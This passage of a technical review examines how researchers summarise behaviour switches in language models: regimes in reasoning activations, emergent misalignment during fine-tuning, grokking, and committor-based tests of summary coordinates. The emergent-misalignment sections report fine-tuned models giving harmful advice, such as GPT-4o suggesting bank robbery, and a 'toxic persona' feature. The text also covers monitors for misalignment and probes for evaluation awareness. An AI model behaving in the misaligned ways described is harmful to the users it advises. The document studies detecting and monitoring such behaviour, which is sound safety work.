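Harrasse and colleagues reduced the dimensionality of the activations with CEBRA, a neural network trained to give neighbouring sentences similar coordinates and to separate sentences that are far apart or come from different problems. Their main finding is that models trained for reasoning move between regimes less uniformly than base models. On problems that both versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved, the average stay in a regime was 2.9 sentences before reasoning training and 8.7 after.

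The predictive gains are small. On the two mathematics benchmarks for which the paper lists them, they were larger in the base model than in the reasoning model in all six comparisons. The gains may also be overestimated, because the regime labels come from the whole response. Regimes seem useful for describing these activations, but one linear map already captures most of what either model can predict.

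Several controls support the regimes. Shuffling the sentences before fitting made the switching model worse than a single linear map in every case. CEBRA could have created the persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together, so Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on random pairs from the same response, and the difference between base and reasoning models remained in all 12 settings. But shuffling also destroys any steady drift across a response, and training on random pairs still rewards the encoder for telling problems apart. Position and topic could therefore still explain part of the structure.

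The regimes correspond to recognisable activities. A second language model labelled each sentence by its role in the reasoning. In the smallest Qwen model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. These matches are more convincing than the one between a regime and stating the final answer, because final answers nearly always come at the end and that regime may only reflect a sentence's position.

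#### Interventions on regimes

In one test, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled which regime's dynamics applied at each step, and predictions became much worse. They call this a causal test, but it changed only the fitted model, not the language model.

A second test did change the language model's activations. Every 20 tokens, the researchers estimated which regime a base model was in and pushed its activations towards the regime that would most likely come next in the reasoning model. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight earlier attempts. With steering, it solved 22% to 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts.

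The comparison figure is zero only because they selected problems with no successes. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and after that it still has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight without steering. Rerunning the unsteered model on the same problems would have given a fair baseline, and pushes of the same size in random directions would have shown whether the direction mattered.

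### Choosing the settings

Anyone fitting these models has to make four choices, and each can go wrong in a way that is possible to detect.

| Choice | Used in the four studies | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Time unit | Layers or sentences | Modes follow activation length or punctuation, or the whole switch fits inside one step |
| Lag | One step | Timescales change with the lag, or two-step transitions do not match $T^2$ |
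| Dimension | 40 components, up to 128 functions, or a learned encoder | A probe finds the behaviour in the full activations but not in the reduced ones |
| Number of regimes | About 2 to 7 | Two regimes have nearly the same dynamics and alternate quickly |

Sentences are a reasonable time unit for long reasoning. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* found that changes between tokens were small and mostly reflected syntax. But if a single sentence produces most of the rise in confidence, as Scalena and colleagues found, the switch is only one transition in each response, which gives a regime model little to learn from. Tokens would be a better unit for short responses, such as those in the parity task.

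The Markov property provides a check on the lag. If the regimes are Markov, the two-step transition probabilities between them are the entries of $T^2$, where $T$ is the one-step transition matrix. Harrasse and colleagues found that regime sequences from reasoning models satisfied this more closely than randomly reordered sequences did, while base models were less consistent.

Fitting too many regimes can make regimes seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a true regime has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, and the fit splits it into two identical copies that are equally likely at each step. Each copy then has only a 45% chance of continuing, and the average stay drops from ten steps to 1.8. Harrasse and colleagues prove that such a split leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only a penalty on the number of parameters, such as the one in BIC, can rule it out.

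Regimes that follow position are harder to spot because they look orderly. If an activation moves steadily along a curve over 40 sentences, a model with four regimes may approximate the curve with four straight pieces. Each regime would last ten sentences, and the regimes would always come in the same order, even though nothing had switched. A simple check is to try to predict the regime from the sentence number alone, both counted from the start and as a fraction of the response's length. A similar check for topic is to see whether the regime stays the same throughout most responses and differs mainly between prompts.

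### Whether a regime predicted a behaviour switch

Only *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* tested a regime model on a defined behaviour switch, from rejecting a false claim to accepting it. The researchers had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason for about 50 sentences at a time about twelve themes, such as vaccines and conspiracy theories. Some runs used neutral questions, and others included misleading prompts at chosen steps. After each step, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score, $P(\text{True})/(P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$.

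The scores clustered near 0 and 1 and moved sharply between them. A model with three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed) predicted whether the final score would exceed 0.5 with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. A small recurrent neural network reached 68% and 65% according to the paper's table, although the text gives a range of 62% to 78% for the baselines.

This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the regime changed before the behaviour did. The paper does not specify how many of the 50 steps the model used for its prediction. If it used most of them, it could have succeeded by using the current belief, which is another "stop now" quantity. The baselines also leave out two simple rules, one based on the current belief score and one based only on whether the run contained misleading prompts. Simulations from the fitted model reproduced the timing of the belief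 shifts, but some of that timing was built in, because the researchers had added a push, estimated from the misled runs, to imitate each misleading prompt.

Harrasse and colleagues came close to predicting outcomes by using regimes to choose among unfinished responses. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four responses, stops them a quarter of the way through the token budget and continues the one with the best score. The score includes a penalty for time spent in regimes that were common in failed responses. PrefixGuard then generates further attempts and picks a final answer. It beat a majority vote over complete responses in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21 problems on which the majority vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

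The score also uses other information from the activations, and the paper does not measure how much the regimes contribute. A probe trained on the same record of successes and failures might perform as well. PrefixGuard also ranks responses by their chance of success without identifying when that chance changed. None of the four studies assigned regimes from only the text so far and compared them with the results of rollouts from the same point.

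## Summaries of switches that happen during training

During training, the network itself changes with each step. Its state consists of the weights, the optimiser's memory (typically running averages of recent gradients) and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Researchers can compute a summary coordinate from the weights or from the activations that each saved checkpoint produces on a fixed set of prompts.

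Examples of switches are much scarcer in training than in generated text. A model usually switches at most once during a training run, so getting a second example usually requires a second run, even if the first has a hundred checkpoints.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted money quickly.

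The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Two models became significantly more misaligned than the same models trained on secure code on both seeds, and three did so on only one. In those three, the other seed shifted in the same direction by a smaller amount, so the difference between seeds may reflect noisy measurement rather than a real difference in outcome.

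When misalignment appears depends on the training data. When training on code produced misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before it appeared. With reckless medical advice, it appeared 39% of the way through. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grows as the training loss falls, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. The training loss is therefore an easily computed baseline for any more elaborate coordinate.

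### Measuring how much the outputs changed

Researchers can locate a switch without deciding in advance what will change. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare a model's outputs just before and just after each candidate point. Let $p(x)$ be the average probability of text $x$ over a few checkpoints before the point, and $q(x)$ the average over the same number after it. Their preferred measure, the linear dissimilarity, simplifies to

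$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

$D$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. If the chance of answering "yes" rises from 10% to 90%, $D$ is 0.64. A peak in $D$ marks a rapid change. $D$ is a sum over far too many texts to calculate directly, but a language model gives the exact probability of any text it writes, so a sample of responses is enough to estimate it.

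A peak in a summary does not show what caused the switch. When Arnold and colleagues prompted the Pythia models with a bare number, the outputs changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because the models encode numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. During training, transitions occurred at different times for different prompts.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) applied this approach to emergent misalignment. They wrote order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or verbose a response is, and had a judge model score each response. The scores depend only on the text, so their dissimilarity cannot exceed the text's. Dividing the scores' dissimilarity by the text's gives the share of the total change that an order parameter captures. These shares can overlap because responses may become blunter and less aligned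 at the same time.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in Arnold and Lörch's experiments, and it shifted after style and persona did. A serious problem can still have a small share. For example, if fine-tuning changes the style so much that $D$ is 1 for the full text, a rise in misaligned responses from 0% to 6% accounts for only 3% of the change.

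Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the weights. Dating the switch by that peak would therefore place it too early.

### The direction of a rank-1 adapter

Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition called a LoRA adapter. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reduced this to a minimum in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, producing broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter changes the matrix's output from $Wx$ to

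$$Wx + s\,b\,(a^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $s$ is a fixed scale. The adapter reads one number from each token, $a^\top x$, and adds that multiple of $b$. All the direct effects of fine-tuning therefore lie along one direction at one layer, although later layers can turn them into many different changes.

Turner and colleagues reported that this direction rotates sharply at the transition. To measure the rotation at step $t$, researchers take the adapter's vector $v$ a few steps earlier and later, subtract the current vector from each, and calculate the cosine similarity:

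$$\cos\bigl(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\bigr)$$

The measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it reverses. Random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a value near 0 can mean a real turn or noise. The measure also needs a vector from five steps later, so it can show when a turn happened only after a short delay.

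Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They ignored steps where the vector had barely moved. The rotation measure spiked around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned responses. They then trained the model on safe advice, followed by risky advice again. The measure oscillated regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

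This counts against the rotation as a general marker of the switch, but the evidence is weakened because Rao and colleagues compared the rotation from the rank-1 run with behaviour from a different run, which had rank-32 adapters throughout the network. They also found that longer answers in the safe dataset largely explained why 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost permanently. Once they matched the answer lengths, they could misalign the model again.

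Low adapter rank may itself favour broad misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced broad misalignment almost to zero, while the model wrote insecure code more often. A very small adapter may have too little capacity to learn the narrow task and may instead strengthen a misaligned persona already in the model. If so, the single direction found in a rank-1 experiment may be partly a result of using such a low rank. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment at rank 32 in very large models, so high rank does not always prevent it.

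### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that kind of persona in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Record how active each feature is, on average, over 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers.
2. Rank the features by how much fine-tuning raised their activity, and keep the top 1,000.
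3. Steer the original model towards each feature and misaligned models away from it. Keep the ten features with the strongest effects on misalignment.
4. Read the training documents that activate each of these features most, to find out what it represents.

Wang and colleagues call the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. It was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted persona. Several of the other features represent sarcasm or satire. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent.

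The feature also separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones perfectly, though this was not a fully independent test because some of the models had also been used to rank the features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering along a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and could return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

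The evidence that the feature gives early warning is less direct. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad data, while misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does. But these were all finished models, and the ones trained on 5% bad data never became misaligned, so the result does not establish that the feature rises before the behaviour within one training run.

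One feature doesn't cover every kind of misalignment. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas steering it towards one of the sarcasm features did make it less accurate. Models trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern of both features and behaviour.

#### Whether the direction is the same for every dataset

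Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a general misalignment direction exists. They extracted contrast directions from models trained on different datasets and compared them by cosine similarity, averaged over layers:

| Model | Datasets | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
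| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

In Olmo, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. A coordinate built from one dataset can therefore fail on another, or even point the wrong way. A shared persona feature could still exist, because the contrast directions may also reflect other changes, such as a tendency to write code.

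Li and colleagues also found a distance, measured before fine-tuning, that predicts which test prompts will show misalignment. They measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training prompts. Closer prompts later produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations are for the best layer in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic. Because the distance is fixed before training begins, it can help in choosing test prompts but cannot track a run's progress.

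#### Seven directions instead of one

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed finetuning runs from checkpoint to checkpoint. They built contrast directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

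One combination of the seven accounted for 78.6% of the variance between runs. Moving along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The distance a run had moved was not enough to tell safe runs from dangerous ones. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. In full fine-tuning, where all the weights change, the distance levelled off within ten steps and no longer measured progress.

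A model that used all seven numbers did much better. On three datasets it had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. These rates are less certain than the total of 468 checkpoints would suggest, because the checkpoints came from only 36 runs, 24 of which became dangerous.

In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% line. The error rates suggest that it rarely came earlier. An early alarm counts as a false alarm, and the 2.0% false-alarm rate across 251 safe checkpoints amounts to five. If both results come from the same monitor, it must have fired at the crossing in at least 15 of the 20 runs. The monitor can detect misalignment with little compute, but these results do not show that it can forecast misalignment.

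### Grokking as escape over a barrier

Grokking, the delayed and abrupt generalisation seen in small networks, is easier to study because researchers can train hundreds of networks. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that the network is stuck in a poor solution until random noise pushes it out.

They study a three-layer linear network with 170 weights that can learn two features. Training penalises large weights, which creates a local minimum of the loss where the network has learned only one feature, or neither. A barrier separates this from the better solution. Training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise acts like heat, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $B$. If $\Delta E$ is the height of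 the barrier, the average escape time $\tau$ follows the same law as many chemical reactions:

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B}$$

The waiting time is exponentially sensitive to $T$. If $\Delta E/T$ is 5, halving the learning rate raises this ratio to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times longer.

A network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). Ersoy and Wiesner then trapped a network by first training it with a stronger penalty, so that it learned only one feature. The network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, a linear fit of $\ln\tau$ against $1/T$ had an $R^2$ of 0.991.

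The fit is good, but a lower learning rate also slows ordinary learning that involves no barrier. Varying the batch size, which they kept at 64, would be a cleaner test. The fitted barrier was 0.15, compared with 0.003 along the easiest path out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. (The stated position of the barrier does not satisfy the paper's own equation, so the smaller figure is doubtful.)

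The larger problem is that the researchers created the barrier that traps the network. Their experiments therefore show that a barrier can cause a long delay and then a sudden improvement, but not that networks which grok from random weights are behind one. A linear network also cannot memorise its training examples, which networks usually do first when they grok.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a similar law on 500 networks trained on modular addition, of which 168 grokked. The time from memorising to generalising was only weakly related to the change in free energy, a quantity that combines the loss with the complexity of the solution. Lakkapragada takes the downward slope as support for the law, although the formula as printed implies an upward one. A second experiment, on a different kind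 of network, was inconclusive. In any case, the law for escape times depends on the height of the barrier, which the difference in free energy between the two end states does not determine.

### Low-dimensional paths and early warnings

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) tracked the attention weights of small transformers as they learned arithmetic modulo 97. The first principal component of each weight matrix's path accounted for 68% to 83% of its variance. A long random walk in a high-dimensional space has about 61% of its variance in its first component, so these percentages are weaker evidence for a single coordinate than they appear. The paths were still significantly more concentrated than simulated random walks. Control runs without weight decay (the penalty on large weights) also had moderately high values, so a high value does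 not by itself indicate grokking.

Xu's early-warning signal measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, take a step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, and repeat in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

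Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the final weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradients did not depend on the weights, the order would make no difference and $\mathcal{D}$ would be zero. A large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved.

At the standard learning rate, the defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised, which happened at around step 1,900 to 3,400. The defect rose first in all 12 runs. It counts as a warning when it exceeds both ten times its starting value and a fixed minimum. But the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold in two arithmetic tasks that the networks never learned to generalise, so the warning may indicate that grokking is possible, but not that it will happen.

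In Xu (2026), *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the defect also rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a nested-bracket task and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on SCAN, which requires translating commands into actions. The remaining SCAN run gave no usable signal. The first principal component's share of the variance was less consistent, beginning to fall before grokking on brackets and arithmetic but after it on SCAN.

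Xu reports that the lead time grows as a power of the grokking time, with exponents of 1.27 for arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for brackets, so in slow runs the lead time is up to 97% of the training time. These fits are not good evidence that the alarm predicts grokking, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the time of the alarm. An alarm that always goes off at step 500 would have lead times of 500, 9,500 and 99,500 steps for networks that grok at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. A power law fits these lead times with an exponent of 1.15 and an $R^2$ of 0.996, even though the alarm contains no information about the network.

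The interventions give some evidence that the defect plays a causal role in grokking. Perturbations that increased the defect made grokking about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on brackets, but had no effect on arithmetic. Suppressing movement outside the low-dimensional path delayed or prevented grokking on all the tasks. This second result is less informative because the path's subspace in the arithmetic experiments has at most 24 of about 290,000 dimensions, and blocking movement in the others would hinder most kinds of learning.

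### When to call it a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking and emergent misalignment phase transitions. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a steep curve from one system does not justify the term. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper without limit as the system grows, while a smooth crossover stays rounded, so telling them apart requires measurements at several sizes.

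For the size, Bi and colleagues use the number $p$ in addition modulo $p$, keeping the network fixed. Their order parameter is the logarithm of a ratio, the variance of the activations in the top five principal components divided by the variance in all the rest. They trained networks on different fractions of the possible sums, with 50 random seeds for each setting, and calculated a version of the Binder cumulant from the order parameter $m$:

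$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4 \rangle}{3 \langle m^2 \rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets denote averages over seeds, so $U$ depends on how widely the seeds differ. At a phase transition, curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in the second, which used larger values of $p$ and more closely spaced fractions.

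The variation between seeds also peaked near the transition. The peak grew with $p$, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off, which is evidence against a smooth crossover. But Bi and colleagues compared only these two curves, and the largest $p$ was 397. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order, with two distinct states at the boundary. Ersoy and Wiesner's barrier requires a first-order transition.

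Bi and colleagues tested a transition that depends on the amount of training data, and they measured it after the networks had settled. This transition can predict which networks will generalise, but not when during training. A similar test for emergent misalignment would first need a suitable measure of size. The number of parameters is a poor choice because models of different sizes usually also differ in architecture and training.

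### A committor over training

The committor has a natural counterpart in training, the probability that a run will switch if it continues from a given checkpoint. Training needs a deadline, because many runs would switch eventually and then the committor would be 1 from the start. Let $s$ be the full training state at step $t$, $\tau_B$ the step at which the run reaches behaviour B, and $T$ the deadline:

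$$q_T(s) = P(\tau_B \le T \mid S_t = s)$$

Researchers could measure it by restarting training:

1. Define B by a test on prompts that are not in the training data, and require several consecutive evaluations to pass it. With 400 responses and a misalignment rate of 6%, a single evaluation has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.
2. Save the weights, the optimiser's memory and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Restarting with a fresh optimiser would change the state.
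3. Restart the run $N$ times, each with a new random order of the data. If the run uses each example only once, shuffle only the examples it has not yet used.
4. Train every copy to the deadline and count the share that reached B.
5. Repeat for checkpoints from several independent runs.

Estimating committors by restarting training from checkpoints takes a lot of compute, but it is manageable for small systems. Twenty restarts from each of 25 checkpoints would take at most 500 runs, as many as Lakkapragada trained in about a week without specialised hardware. At a checkpoint with a committor of one half, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.11. For emergent misalignment, rank-1 adapters would limit the compute needed, although the results might not apply to larger adapters.

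No published study appears to have measured a committor over training. Lakkapragada's runs give the average chance of grokking from the start of training, about 34%, but not how that chance changes between checkpoints. Ersoy and Wiesner come closest by restarting training from trapped networks. However, they put the networks in the trap themselves, and they measure how long the escape takes, not the chance of escape.

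Restarts could also test the barrier account of grokking, which conflicts with evidence that a general solution grows gradually during the plateau. Under the barrier account, a network makes no progress until it escapes, so the expected remaining time is the same from any checkpoint on the plateau. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs, copies restarted after 3,000 epochs should need another 5,500 on average, but only about 2,500 if the solution is growing steadily.

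## Testing whether a summary is good enough

A coordinate can be a poor summary of the switch between two behaviours even if it separates them and fits its training data well. It makes sense to test first whether the coordinate predicts the outcome, then whether the prediction holds on new data, and finally whether moving the coordinate changes the behaviour.

### The committor histogram test

The histogram test detects a missing variable. If a coordinate contains everything relevant to the outcome, all partial responses with the same coordinate value have the same committor:

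1. Choose a narrow range of the coordinate, such as values where the predicted committor is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Pick about 100 partial responses in that range at random, each from a different prompt that was not used in training.
3. Sample 20 rollouts from each one and record the share that end in B.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of these shares.
5. Repeat for other ranges of the coordinate.

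The numbers come from *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism* (2025), a study of simulated liquids as they freeze. All the cases in this table have an average committor of 0.5, so only the spread distinguishes them:

| True committors | Expected standard deviation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.11 | Rollout noise explains the whole spread |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | A missing variable matters |
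| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.45 | A missing variable nearly decides the outcome |

The angles $\phi$ and $\psi$ of alanine dipeptide give the second pattern, and the distance between two ions in water gives something close to the third. With 100 partial responses, the standard deviation varies by about 0.008 by chance, so the test can miss true variation in the committor if its standard deviation is below about 0.06. In the freezing study, a coordinate passes if the histogram peaks near 0.5. A broad histogram can also peak there, so researchers should report the standard deviation too.

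A histogram can also be narrow but centred on the wrong value, such as 0.2, which means no variable is missing and the coordinate only needs rescaling. *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) used the test to choose between two approximate committors, which placed the halfway surface on opposite sides of a region where the molecule gets trapped. The histogram showed that one was a good approximation and the other was qualitatively wrong.

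Two rollouts per partial response are enough for a rough version of the test. If the true committor is $q$, the two disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Among 100 partial responses with a committor of 0.5, about 50 pairs should disagree. If half the committors are 0.05 and half are 0.95, only about 10 pairs should. AIMMD, a method for learning the committors of molecules, stops training when a similar count matches its prediction. Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning*, criticise it for omitting the full histogram test. A single total can match the prediction even when the predicted committors are wrong, because errors in different regions can cancel.

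### Finding the missing variable

If the histogram is too broad, the best way to look for the missing variable is to compare the partial responses with high committors to those with low committors. Both groups have the same coordinate value by construction, so something else must explain the difference. Good candidates include the current answer, the token position, sparse autoencoder features, and activations from other layers or earlier tokens.

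A researcher can test a candidate variable by fitting the rollout counts with the coordinate alone, then with the coordinate and the candidate together. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* requires each added variable to raise the log-likelihood by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, which is 3.8 for 2,000 independent rollouts. This threshold is too lenient for a search through thousands of candidates. If a researcher tried all 2,560 entries of an activation and none were relevant, about 15 would pass by chance. Any variable found by such a search therefore needs confirmation on new prompts.

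The summary also needs a second histogram test. In the paper's example, a chloride ion replaces the chlorine atom in a small molecule. The usual coordinate, the difference between two bond lengths, gave a rather flat histogram. Adding a measure of how the surrounding water shifts electric charge improved the log-likelihood by 19 times the minimum and narrowed the histogram. A third variable improved the log-likelihood further but not the histogram. This variable predicted outcomes well near the barrier, where the data for the fit came from, but it could take the same value in states far from the barrier.

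The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model began its response to predict whether it would answer correctly. For gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had an AUC of 0.76. With ordinary decoding, the small network did little or no better than the linear probe. A nonlinear probe is therefore worth trying before concluding that an activation lacks the missing variable.

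### Held-out likelihood and calibration

A calibration check tests whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Researchers group partial responses by predicted committor and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its rollouts that ended in B. This detects errors such as predictions inflated by oversampling B.

A summary can be perfectly calibrated even if it is missing a variable. For example, if half the committors are 0.05 and half are 0.95, predicting 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated. The likelihood of rollouts from new prompts detects both miscalibration and missing variables. In this example, the average negative log-likelihood per rollout is 0.69 for the constant prediction and 0.20 for the true committors.

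An average loss can hide errors in part of the committor's range. Minh and Sarupria point out that AIMMD concentrates its training data around a committor of 0.5, which makes its predictions less accurate elsewhere. The relevant variables can also change during a transition. In *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish*, Breebaart, Lazzeri and colleagues (2025) simulated a small molecule leaving a ring-shaped one. Distance mattered most at first, but the molecule's orientation and hydrogen bonds became more important later. Researchers should therefore check calibration and the histogram over several ranges.

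### Simple baselines

A coordinate can predict well by tracking something much simpler than the network's progress towards a switch. Three baselines detect the most common cases.

Models often settle on an answer at a similar stage of each response, so a coordinate that only measures position can look informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an arithmetic answer as settled once the model would answer correctly if made to answer immediately at any point from then on. By this definition, models mostly settled near the end of their reasoning. A position-only baseline should use the token count, because the fraction of the response completed can't be known until the response ends. Comparing partial responses at the same position is a stricter test.

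If a classifier that reads only the text does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, compared probes with a text classifier based on weighted word counts. The probes were only slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned but much better afterwards, which suggests that the earlier predictions came largely from the prompt.

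How well a probe appears to perform depends on the strength of the text baseline. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and used probes to predict the types of upcoming events. The probes did better than overall event frequencies at least four events ahead, but they reliably beat classifiers that used a modern text-embedding model only for the next event. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could predict upcoming tokens in general text, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than word frequencies.

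A probe may only be detecting an answer the model has already written. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, agents moved around a grid, and direction words appeared as explicit answers 29 times before the action was settled and 1,751 times after. Including the later tokens would make prediction much easier, so researchers should report results separately for tokens before the first mention of the answer.

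### New prompts, new models and new seeds

A coordinate that beats these baselines may still work on only one dataset. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes meant to detect whether a model recognises it is being tested, using a marker in the model's output as the label. One contrast direction had an AUC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning tasks. But across four benchmarks, each contrast direction had a median AUC between 0.45 and 0.56, and all were below 0.5 on real chatbot conversations. The best trained probe had a median of only 0.661. Zhang and colleagues' probe for $\delta$ also lost accuracy on a reworded template, so a useful test needs at least several templates.

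To test whether a summary transfers to a new model, researchers can repeat the whole procedure on that model and check whether the new coordinate performs as well. They can't simply reuse the original direction, because the entries of the new model's activations have different meanings. If the procedure works in only one model, the coordinate may still be useful there, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

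Retraining with different random seeds shows whether the data determine the coordinate. Mori and colleagues describe ten neural networks trained from different seeds to predict the committor of alanine dipeptide. The networks had different numbers of layers and nodes, but most pairs of coordinates had a correlation above 0.99, and the same inputs mattered in each. It is better to compare the coordinate's values on new data than to compare weights, since different weights can give the same values when inputs carry overlapping information. It also helps to resample the training prompts. Dhor and Chen's most relevant modes, for example, changed considerably when they repeated the selection on new data.

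### The intervention test

The previous tests concern prediction. To test for control, researchers move the coordinate and measure what happens:

1. Add a vector that changes the coordinate by an amount seen in ordinary responses, in each direction.
2. Sample rollouts and measure the share that end in B.
3. Repeat with at least 20 random vectors of the same length.
4. Check for side effects, such as repetition, lower accuracy or changes in unrelated behaviour.

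Researchers can test whether the coordinate $s$ is a causal measure of progress by changing it and checking whether the committor changes as predicted. Suppose the average committor is 0.2 where $s = 0.3$ and 0.8 where $s = 0.7$. If $s$ is causal, pushing a partial response from 0.3 to 0.7 should raise its committor to about 0.8. If the committor rises only to 0.25, either most of the relationship between $s$ and the outcome is not causal, or the researchers pushed along the wrong vector. Many vectors change $s$ by the same amount, and a contrast direction is often a better choice than the probe's own weights.

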